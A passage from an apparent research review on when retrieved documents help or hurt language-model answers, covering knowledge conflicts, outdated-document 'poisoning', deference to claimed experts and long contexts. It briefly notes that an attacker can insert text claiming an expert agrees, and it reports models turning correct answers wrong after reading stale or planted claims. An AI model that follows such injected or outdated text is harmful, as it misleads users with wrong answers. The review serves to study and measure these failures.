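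Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and reports that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed results by at most one point. But if most of the passages mention it incidentally, removing 15% would not reveal the problem. The errors are also consistent with incidental mentions. About a quarter of the 7B model's failures were refusals. The 3B model refused when asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, replying that it could not tell from the context. Pandey counts refusals as failures to extract the answer, but that reply is correct if the passage only happens to contain the composer's name.

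So the study suggests that poor passages can make a small model lose more correct answers than it gains, even when it answers very few questions correctly without them. The study is only weak evidence that small models cannot extract answers from passages.

### Lucky answers look like knowledge

The finding that the 7B model lost 51.2% of its known answers has a different problem. Pandey, like most researchers, counts an answer as known if the model got it right once. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and any change to the prompt, even one that adds no information, will cause the model to get some of them wrong.

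Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model always gets 30 of 100 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. On the first run it answers about 40 correctly, 10 of them by luck. On a second run with no evidence, about 5 of the 10 lucky answers become wrong, and about 5 of the 10 unlucky ones become right. A researcher who had supplied evidence that had no effect on the second run would report h = 5/40, or 12.5%, and g = 5/60, or 8.3%.

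Luck therefore inflates both h and g, but the two errors cancel, so the net change is correctly zero here. For the same reason, Pandey's net change of −3.0 is more trustworthy than the 51.2% behind it. The models in *RAG-Stress* lost 12% and 14% of known answers when given correct evidence, but luck alone could produce losses of that size. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a correct closed-book answer is not proof of stable knowledge.

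The amount of luck in a model's answers varies a great deal. In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025), several older chatbots answered the same questions from Japan's dietitian exam in ten sessions each. The chatbot with the most correct answers overall gave the right answer in all ten sessions for only 10% of the questions.

Multiple-choice tests make the problem easy to estimate. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026; unrelated to *RAG-Stress*) used four-option questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of them correctly without documents. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 23% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly, so nearly half of the answers counted as known would be lucky guesses. For Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 86.7%, the same calculation gives about one in twenty. Luck therefore exaggerates h most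 for weak models, and comparing h between a weak model and a strong one can mislead.

Luck is unlikely to explain everything. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studied a related case, in which models switch answers after a user mildly disagrees. The disagreement increased switching by about 40 points more on questions that were borderline for the model than on questions it was certain about. But in the most affected models, about half of the total effect still came from questions they were certain about.

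Running the same prompt twice is the obvious control, but it does not always reveal whether a correct answer was lucky. *In RAG We Trust?* found that repeating identical prompts changed whether the answer was correct in only 1 of 147 runs. A model this consistent gives the same lucky answer twice, and the luck shows only when the wording changes. Models that run on a provider's servers can be much less consistent. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested three of them on multiple-choice questions, and for two, repeating the prompt changed answers about as often as reordering the options did.

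A better control would take three steps:

1. Decide which answers are known from several closed-book runs with different wordings.
2. Ask those questions again in the evidence prompt, with a neutral note in place of the documents, and record how many answers go wrong.
3. Subtract that rate from the rate with real documents.

What remains is the harm that the documents cause. The same subtraction on unknown questions gives a cleaner g.

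Pandey's study has no such control, but luck should affect both sides of one of its comparisons equally. The 7B model lost 51.2% of its known answers with ordinary passages and 41.6% with oracle passages, so about ten points of harm depended on which passages it received. This difference was statistically significant. For the 1.5B and 3B models it was not, which Pandey takes as a sign that the mere presence of text causes the harm. But if the oracle passages were mostly incidental mentions, the study compared two kinds of poor passage.

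Some developers now try to train models not to rely on lucky guesses. The training method *ERA* (2026) teaches a model to decline when neither its own knowledge nor the documents support an answer, and treats even a correct guess in that case as a response to avoid.

### Do stronger models gain less?

If g and h were the same for every model, the answer would be yes, because each extra point of k would lower the net change by g + h points. Yang and colleagues came close to these conditions in their tests. They turned 14,042 exam questions into documents that stated the correct answers, then tested the models on a sample of 700 questions. They also tested a mixed collection, in which about 79% of the retrieved text came from altered versions of those documents. Some alterations were harmless, but others asserted a wrong answer.

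| Model | No documents | Accurate documents | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% |

With accurate documents, every model scored near 100%, so each gained roughly the points it had been missing, from 56 for Llama down to 13 for Sonnet. These documents are much more convenient than anything a real search would return, but they make the relationship between a model's starting score and its gain easy to see.

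With the mixed collection, the three models that knew least gained accuracy, while the two that knew most lost it (Qwen's loss of 1.5 points is within the margin of error). This pattern seems to fit the break-even formula, but k cannot fully explain the results. Opus and Qwen started 4.5 points apart. Since g + h cannot exceed 2, that difference in k could make their net changes differ by at most 9 points. They actually differed by 18, so at least half of the gap comes from differences in how the two models handled the documents.

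Medical exam questions are a more realistic test. Zhou and colleagues gave fifteen systems passages that supported the right answer to 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Seven large commercial models averaged 87.8% without documents, 91.4% when told to trust the documents, and 89.6% when allowed to prefer their own knowledge. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 59.1% to about 80% under either instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 88.9% to 86.3% and 84.2% under the two instructions, even though the passages were correct. If it fixed 70% of its failures, as the 8-billion-parameter models did on trivia, then even the smaller drop would mean it lost about 12% of its known answers. These comparisons have no confidence intervals, and the prompt without documents was worded differently, so a drop of two or three points for one model is weak evidence. The contrast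 between gains of about 20 points for the open models and 2 to 4 points for the commercial ones is much stronger evidence.

But g and h do change with capability. In Pandey's results, g rose and h fell as the Qwen models grew, which doubled the break-even point for ordinary evidence from 6.7% to 13.5%. The larger model did no better overall, because its k doubled as well.

Among small models, the stronger ones can gain more from retrieval, contrary to the usual expectation. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. On most tests, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for the smaller and less-trained models. On the multiple-choice tests, however, accuracy improved more for the larger and better-trained ones. In terms of the formula, g grew faster than the room for improvement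 shrank. Both results can hold because a passage can make the correct option more likely without making it more likely than the wrong options. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold where k is already high.

Singh and colleagues also found that a model can fail to recall an answer from text it saw in training. Retrieving passages from the model's own training data gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving new text. A strong model can therefore still benefit from documents it was trained on, as long as it can't recall them unaided.

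Only the kh term lowers accuracy, so a system could in principle avoid the harm by supplying evidence only when the model needs it. With perfect selection, the invented model with k = 0.9 would gain 3 points instead of losing 6. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when, according to Pandey, Mallen and colleagues studied how the popularity of a question's subject affects whether retrieval helps.

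Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict how much retrieval would improve the answer to each question. For Falcon3-10B, retrieval helped on average on all three of their question sets, but it lowered the quality score on more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions. That figure includes small drops, because they used graded measures of similarity to the reference answer. Statistics on the question's wording and the document collection were useless as predictors. Predictions improved when they also drew on the retrieved passages, and were best when they drew on the model's answers as well. Predictions based on the model's internal state before it answered were fairly close to the best and took much less computation. Using retrieval only where they predicted a gain gave better answers than using it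 for every question.

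## When a document contradicts what a model knows, which does the model follow?

The most direct way for a document to turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one is to contradict it. Researchers have studied such knowledge conflicts since at least 2021. In some early experiments, models tended to keep a memorised answer, while in others they dropped it almost every time a document contradicted it.

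### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained T5, a model that predates ChatGPT, to answer questions from a passage. They then tested it on passages in which they had replaced the answer with another of the same type. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but when asked whom the US fought in the First World War, T5 still answered Germany. Among questions it had answered correctly from the original text, T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on the Natural Questions dataset, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news stories. Larger versions relied more on memorised answers. Longpre and colleagues treated this reliance as a fault, because they expected a model to follow its passage, and they nearly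 eliminated it by training on altered passages.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, attributed much of this reliance on memory to training. T5 had learned from one retrieved passage per question. A single passage contains the answer at most about half the time, so this training encourages a model to rely on memory. They also tested a related model already trained with 100 passages per question, which together included the answer for 89% of questions. It kept the original answer in 2.4% of conflicts. Given a single altered passage, it kept the original answer 1.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a model trained with one passage. This suggests that retrieval quality during training mattered more than the number of passages in the prompt.

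Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected the altered passages themselves. Swapping one name leaves clues behind, as in a passage that makes London the capital of the USA and also the home of the Washington Monument. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, in four steps:

1. The model answered a question without documents and wrote a short background text supporting its answer.
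2. ChatGPT wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer.
3. A separate program checked that each text supported its answer, and the researchers dropped questions on which the model changed its mind after reading its own background text.
4. The model read the opposing passage and chose between its earlier answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

The models usually kept their original answer when the contradicting passage was made by swapping a name, but usually changed it when the passage was fluent. When given fluent passages supporting both answers, they tended to choose the one that matched their memory.

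A high rate of following does not imply a high rate of harm here, because Xie and colleagues also included questions the models had answered wrongly. GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of the questions in PopQA, one of their two question sets. One "opposing" passage correctly named Otto Preminger as the producer of *The Cardinal*, so a model that followed it corrected its own wrong answer.

### Confidence and plausibility

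Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, separated documents that correct a model from documents that introduce errors. They used 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by varying amounts, multiplying doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names to three degrees, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

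The table covers only conflicts in which either the document or the model's closed-book answer was right. When the document was wrong, the remaining percentages are answers that matched neither the document nor the closed-book answer, and when the document was right, they also include cases in which the model kept its own wrong answer.

| Model | Document wrong: model kept its right answer | Document wrong: model adopted the error | Document right: model adopted the correction |
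|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus accepted corrections as readily as GPT-4o but adopted about half as many errors, so it was better at distinguishing corrections from errors, not just more resistant to changing its answers.

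Plausibility and confidence each explain part of the pattern. Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. For every 10 percentage points that this probability rose, the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. The effect is weak, since even a completely certain model would follow documents only 10 to 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

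Their remedy uses the same probabilities to choose between two answers, one given with the document and one without. The system keeps the answer with the higher average probability. On a mix of right and wrong documents, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Probabilities are distributed differently with and without a document, so a second version compares percentiles, ranking each answer's probability against those of other answers produced under the same condition. This version reached 75.4%.

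The remedy also makes models reject more good documents. Before any correction, the error rates that Wu and colleagues give for this test are exactly half those in the table, apparently because they are shares of all conflicts and the document is wrong in only half of them. On the table's scale, the percentile version cut GPT-4o's adoption of errors from 61% to 21%, but it raised the share of correct documents that GPT-4o overrode with its own wrong answer from 4% to 17%. At those rates, the remedy improves accuracy only if the document is wrong in at least a quarter of conflicts. The test set's creators acknowledge that it contains more errors than real collections do, so the remedy could lower accuracy in a well-maintained collection.

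### Are there three kinds of conflict?

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) argues that these findings clash because the experiments put models in different situations, which it calls regimes, each with its own main cause and prediction.

| Situation | Main cause of the outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees one contradicting document | Quality of the document | A coherent document wins, however well the model knows the fact |
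| The model has already stated its answer, or sees evidence for both sides | How well the model knows the fact | Models defend well-known facts more often |
| The prompt specifies which source to use | The instruction | The instruction can reverse the outcome of either other situation |

On this account, word-swapped and fluent passages both belong in the first row, though they differ in quality. A model's preference for its memory when it sees both sides belongs in the second row.

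Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, sorted by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a proxy for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. The contradicting document was a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the second situation, the conversation already contained the model's closed-book answer, and the user then said a new source disagreed. In the third, 100 of the questions came with an instruction to use either the document or the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's claim.

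| Model | One document, obscure subject | One document, famous subject | After answering, obscure subject | After answering, famous subject | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
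| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted its claim almost every time. The results mostly fit the predictions, although Llama stuck to famous facts even when a single document contradicted them, and Gemini rarely stuck to them at all. The instruction had the largest effect, but the prompt that favoured the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, so the drop in the last column reflects both the instruction and the warning.

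The account explains the older studies less well. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the document, so the comparison by Xie and colleagues is still the best evidence that quality matters. According to the account, Chen and colleagues found low memorisation because their model was given many passages, but it memorised just as little when it was given only one. *ClashEval* also fits the account poorly. Its models were given a single document, yet their confidence affected whether they followed it, and GPT-4o kept about a third of its right answers.

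Some of the disagreements between studies are also smaller than the account implies. The account states that the models tested by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document 47% of the time. In the table where Chen and colleagues reproduce that result, 47% of answers followed the document and 17% kept the original answer. The two papers do differ, but not in the way the account tries to explain.

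A model told to answer from its own knowledge may still follow a document that contradicts it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept only the answers it gave consistently. They then told the model to answer from its own knowledge and supplied a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model's answer was that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage attributed them to the planet's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with the agreeing passage, 33.7% with the plausible contradiction and 71.8% with the absurd one.

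The fall to 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 was bad at ignoring a passage when told to. It doesn't show that the model believed something false, because each question has two or more acceptable answers, and Sun and colleagues counted whichever one the model believed as correct. The 89.2% is also not a closed-book score, since the prompt already contained a passage that supported the answer. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with the absurd passage than with the agreeing one.

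GPT-5.5 followed a similar instruction far better than GPT-5.2 did, adopting only 6.1% of the contradicting claims in the five-model test. It is newer, and its prompt included the warning about errors. It was also given only one sentence, while GPT-5.2 was given a full passage on a disputed question. Neither study can show which of these differences mattered.

### Documents that used to be right

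Most of the contradicting texts described so far were invented for experiments, but real document collections often contain documents that were correct when written and no longer are. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases from official sources in which earlier guidance or rules were reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each case comes with a current document and an outdated one, both containing only a year and a recommendation.

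Twelve models first answered the medical questions without documents. They scored 61% to 90% on the recent reversals and 88% to 100% on 33 reversals that had been settled for years. The difference was statistically significant for ten of the models, though the recent questions may simply be harder.

The main test counts an answer as poisoned if the model gets it right without documents but not after reading the outdated one. With a neutral prompt, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. The losses rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Each model had only about 50 eligible questions. With the instruction, each lost 19 more answers and regained none. Lucky guesses without documents may explain some of the losses under the neutral prompt, but not the increase, because both prompts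 used the same questions.

Four open models took the test with the stronger prompt in all four subjects. The table shows the share of right answers they lost.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

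The larger models lost fewer correct answers than the smaller ones in software but more in medicine, so size gave no consistent protection. Knowing the subject well did not protect a model either. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document.

When the same models were given current documents on the medical questions, they kept all their right answers and corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong ones, depending on the model. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use evidence but cannot judge whether it still applies. That conclusion seems fair for medicine, where the models almost always accepted current documents and accepted outdated ones nearly as often. It seems too strong for software, where the models kept most of their right answers even though they were told to give them up.

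If models nearly always followed a single contradicting document, as the three-regimes account suggests, they should have lost far more than 30% or 37% of their answers under the neutral prompt. The results probably differ because Ahmed and colleagues tested only questions the models had answered correctly. In the five-model study, closed-book accuracy was 40% to 62%, so the models often had no correct answer to lose.

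### Does it help to know when a document expires?

Ahmed and colleagues next took 50 reversals with a documented changeover date. They showed models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old recommendation still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. The score is the rate at which the model gave the old answer on the earlier date minus the rate on the later one. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

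| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models were nearly perfect once the prompt stated when the old recommendation stopped applying. The low scores in the first column are not as bad as they look, because much old guidance is still valid and the year alone doesn't show which. Without an expiry date, a model can answer correctly only if it already knows about the reversal and follows that knowledge rather than the document. Stating the date removes both requirements, but someone first has to find out that the guidance has expired and record it.

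Some models labelled a recommendation as superseded or uncertain when asked about it directly, but still followed it when answering. Llama labelled every outdated document as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label was weak evidence that a document was outdated.

The researchers also tested for a causal effect inside the two large models. They took the internal numbers that a model had computed at the question's date in one version of a prompt and copied them into the other version. They did this for up to 20 questions per model, using only questions on which the model had switched answers as expected. The copying shifted the preference between the old and new answers by 23.08 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) in Qwen and 7.82 in Llama. Copying the numbers at the document's date, which was the same in both versions,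 shifted it by 0.04 logits or less.

The design nearly guarantees these large shifts. The two prompts differ only in the question's date, and the researchers made the copy at the model's first layer, so the procedure is almost the same as retyping the date. Retyping it gave shifts of 23.07 and 7.78. The later steps are more informative because they showed that the date reaches the final decision partly through attention, the mechanism that carries information from one part of a text to another. The components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. Large models therefore seem to handle a stated expiry date with a general ability to compare quantities, rather than a special sense of whether a document is out of date.

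Filtering the documents beforehand helped less. When each set contained one current and two outdated documents, ranking them by both relevance and recency cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

### A claim with no evidence behind it

Models will also abandon answers when given much less than a document. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added one sentence to multiple-choice questions, saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. They tested four models on 1,000 questions in each of five languages, with eleven versions of each prompt, which gave 220,000 answers. They counted how often a model that chose the right option without the added sentence switched to the wrong option named in the sentence.

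The models switched 41.1% of the time when the sentence credited the wrong option to a subject expert, and 12.5% of the time when it credited the same option to most people who had seen the question. Other versions described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

| Model | Expert | Majority | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
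| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

The questions were hard, and the models averaged 49.2% without an added sentence, so some of the answers they changed were probably guesses. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence makes a model switch to the same wrong option. Such switches could affect how to read the smallest percentages in the table, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between experts and majorities. The models had to reply with a single letter and without extended reasoning, so the rates may differ when a model can reason at length first.

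The models switched less often on easier questions. In English, they switched 6.6% of the time on questions that the other three models had all answered correctly and 27.8% of the time on questions that none of those three had. This is consistent with *ClashEval*, which found that less confident models are more likely to follow a document.

### When is it right to defer?

Ravikiran and Vohra add that their results do not settle when it is rational for a model to defer. When every claim in a test is false, a model that ignores them all scores best, but ignoring every claim would be a bad policy for a model that is wrong half the time.

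A simple calculation gives a better standard. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and a source that is right with probability r names a different option. If their mistakes are independent, and neither favours any particular wrong option, the odds that the model's answer is right against the source's are:

p(1 − r) : r(1 − p)

A model should switch to the source's answer if the source's reliability, r, is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer, p. For example, a model that is 50% sure should ignore a source that is right 20% of the time and follow one that is right 90% of the time. Gemma came closest to doing this, even though it has the highest rate of switching for experts in the table. GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate, but it hardly reacted to the stated reliability, so its low rate is not clearly a strength.

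Deferring to experts could have made these models more accurate overall. Their accuracy was 84.9% when the expert chose the right option, 30.0% when the expert chose a wrong one, and 49.9% when an irrelevant sentence replaced the expert's. At these rates, the expert sentence raises accuracy if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time, as most subject experts presumably are. The real threshold may be somewhat higher, because the researchers picked the wrong options at random and a real expert's mistakes would be more plausible.

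Results with outdated medical documents lead to a different conclusion. Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 questions correctly without documents and all 87 with current ones. With outdated ones, it kept only 6 of its 64 right answers. If outdated documents corrected none of its wrong answers, documents raise its accuracy only when more than about 72% of them are current. For GPT-5.5, the threshold is about 95%, assuming that it took the same 87 questions and would also get them all right with current documents. A stronger model therefore needs a larger share of current documents to benefit from following them. GPT-5.5 nevertheless followed the documents about as much as the weaker models did.

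The main argument for deferring to the document is that a model often can't check a claim. A document that contradicts its training may be wrong or may report something that changed after training ended. When the model can't tell which, the sensible policy is to go by how reliable such documents usually are. The model rarely has that information, but the people who maintain the collection are much more likely to, and they can put it in the prompt, like the expiry dates given to the large models. The argument is much weaker when anyone can add text to the prompt, because an attacker can easily write that an expert agrees.

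In some tasks, a model should follow the document even if the document is wrong. A lawyer may want to know what a contract states, and a novelist may want answers that fit an invented world. Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem in grading. GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer matched the expected one. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was yes. The answer matched, but it also repeated remedies from a deliberately absurd passage, including sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o correctly recognized that the advice was dangerous, but it marked the answer incorrect for that reason, when its task was only to check for a match.

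Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested whether models can adapt their behaviour to users' different instructions. They gave four models three instructions: use only the documents, prefer the documents, or prefer your own knowledge. The documents agreed with the model's knowledge, contradicted it or were irrelevant. No model handled all nine combinations of instruction and document type correctly on more than half of the questions. This standard is demanding, because a model that got each combination right 92% of the time, independently, would pass on only 47% of questions. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B passed on almost none.

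When the documents contradicted what the models knew, instructing the models to answer only from the documents raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by nearly 20 points but lowered that of the Llama-3.1 models by up to 10.2 points. When the documents agreed with what the models knew, the same instruction lowered accuracy for both families, and most of the new errors were refusals to answer.

A model can also tell the user that its sources disagree. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model should avoid giving a single answer when its evidence conflicts, but their attempts to train models to do this were only moderately successful. Newer models still have difficulty with this. Sun and colleagues gave six models two passages that plausibly contradicted each other and scored whether they reported both answers. The F1 scores ranged from 41.2 to 60.9 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7,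 no better than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, which scored 60.2.

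## Why can correct or irrelevant text make answers worse?

A document can also make an answer worse without contradicting the correct one. It may be accurate but irrelevant, or it may contain the answer among pages of other material. Adding such text can cause harm in four ways: it lengthens the prompt, it may move the useful passage to a worse position, it gives the model irrelevant text to read, and some of that text may be about something easily confused with the subject of the question, such as a drug with a similar use. A simple comparison of accuracy with and without documents combines these effects, so separating them takes different experiments.

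| Source of loss | What the experiment changes | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The amount of blank or hidden filler | The evidence and the question |
| Position | The place of the useful passage | The rest of the text |
| Irrelevant text | Whether the filler is blank or readable | The length of the prompt |
| A similar but different subject | How closely the other passages resemble the useful one | The number of passages |

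### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the question and the evidence needed to answer it, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. If accuracy on the problems falls while copying stays exact, the model can still find the text but is worse at using it.

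On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% without filler and 39.0% with 30,000 tokens of it, even though it copied 97% of the problems perfectly in both cases. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost two thirds of its margin over chance. Mistral-7B fell from 54.1% to 37.2% with 15,000 tokens of filler, while its copying slightly improved. At 30,000 tokens its copying got much worse, so the further loss of accuracy is harder to interpret.

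Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another test, they prevented the model from attending to the filler, so that only the gap between evidence and question remained. They also put the blank spaces before the evidence, which left the evidence right next to the question. The table shows the percentage points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler on the exam and on a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50.

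| Filler | Llama, addition | Llama, exam | Mistral, addition | Mistral, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | 85.0 | 24.2 | 66.0 | 20.3 |
| Blank spaces in between | 48.0 | 20.2 | 28.0 | 14.0 |
| Hidden filler in between | 50.0 | 21.1 | 34.0 | 11.8 |
| Blank spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

On the addition task, the essays lowered Llama's score by 37 points more than the same number of blank spaces did, so the readable text did a lot of harm. Putting the evidence next to the question prevented another 28-point loss. On the exam, Llama lost about 20 points even when the filler was blank, regardless of where it was placed. A researcher who compared only a short prompt with a long one full of essays might have attributed all of these losses to distraction.

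The experiments show harm from distance between the evidence and the question and from visible filler, both of which usually come with length, but they do not quite show that length alone does the harm. Hidden filler still increased the distance, and the model could still attend to blank spaces placed before the evidence. No condition removed both the added distance and the visible filler. Hiding filler placed before the evidence would do so, but it would leave almost the same computation as in the short prompt, because these two models represent positions by the distances between tokens.

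The exam test also does not fully reproduce retrieval, because its "evidence" was the exam question itself, which the filler separated from the answer options. The addition task is closer to reading a retrieved document because it requires looking up values in a list.

Filler harmed larger commercial models much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the exam and nothing on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on the exam and gained 6.2 on school mathematics problems. These models are old by current standards, but Llama lost 20.2 points, which shows how much the effect of the same filler depends on the model.

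Du and colleagues partly remedied the problem by having the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from the copy in a fresh, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. The method works only if the model can find the relevant text.

### Long collections of documents

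Real document collections add more than blank space. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on fictional records. Software filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer that no model could have learned in training. Differences in what the models already knew, which explain much of the variation in other studies, therefore cannot explain these results.

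Some questions required a fact from one document, and others required counting or comparing across several. A third group was about people, things or details missing from the documents, so any specific answer counted as invented. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is) and reported the best setting for each model.

Of the 35 models, 26 were tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop in accuracy from the shorter length to the longer was 10.4 points. One tiny model improved by 3.8 points, probably by chance, since it was wrong most of the time at both lengths. The table shows some of the others.

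| Model | Accuracy, 32,000 tokens | Accuracy, 128,000 tokens | Invented answers, 32,000 tokens | Invented answers, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 17.6% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4% | 87.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.5% | 72.0% | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | 26.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | 41.7% | 53.9% |

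Invented answers became more common for 19 of the 26 models, but the median rise was 2.7 points. Roig argues that invented answers cause much of the loss of accuracy, but that seems doubtful for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which lost 26.5 points of accuracy while its rate of invented answers rose by 4.1 points. Even if every question had been about something missing, the extra invented answers would explain less than a sixth of the loss.

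Finding facts and recognising that a fact is missing also seem to be separate skills. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the questions about missing information.

A good result at one context length is weak evidence of how a model will do at a longer one. Eleven models were also tested at 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 had lost the least accuracy at 128,000, but its accuracy fell to 57.1% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 13.8% of the questions about missing information at 128,000 tokens and to 71.6% at 200,000, while Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose only from 8.0% to 11.2%.

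Roig's test measures the combined effect of a larger collection, not the effect of length alone. Longer prompts contained more documents, and because all the documents came from templates, many of the added ones probably looked like the one the model needed. Questions that require counting across documents also get harder when there is more to count.

### More passages

Adding more search results involves a similar trade-off, because each extra passage may supply a missing answer but lower-ranked passages are less likely to be relevant. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) varied the number of passages from 1 to 50 for eight models, using general and biomedical questions. GPT-3.5 and two FLAN models (descendants of T5) generally improved up to about ten passages or more and then levelled off, although FLAN peaked at a single passage on the biomedical questions. The Llama 2 and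 Llama 3 models and Claude Haiku peaked at fewer than five passages and then declined.

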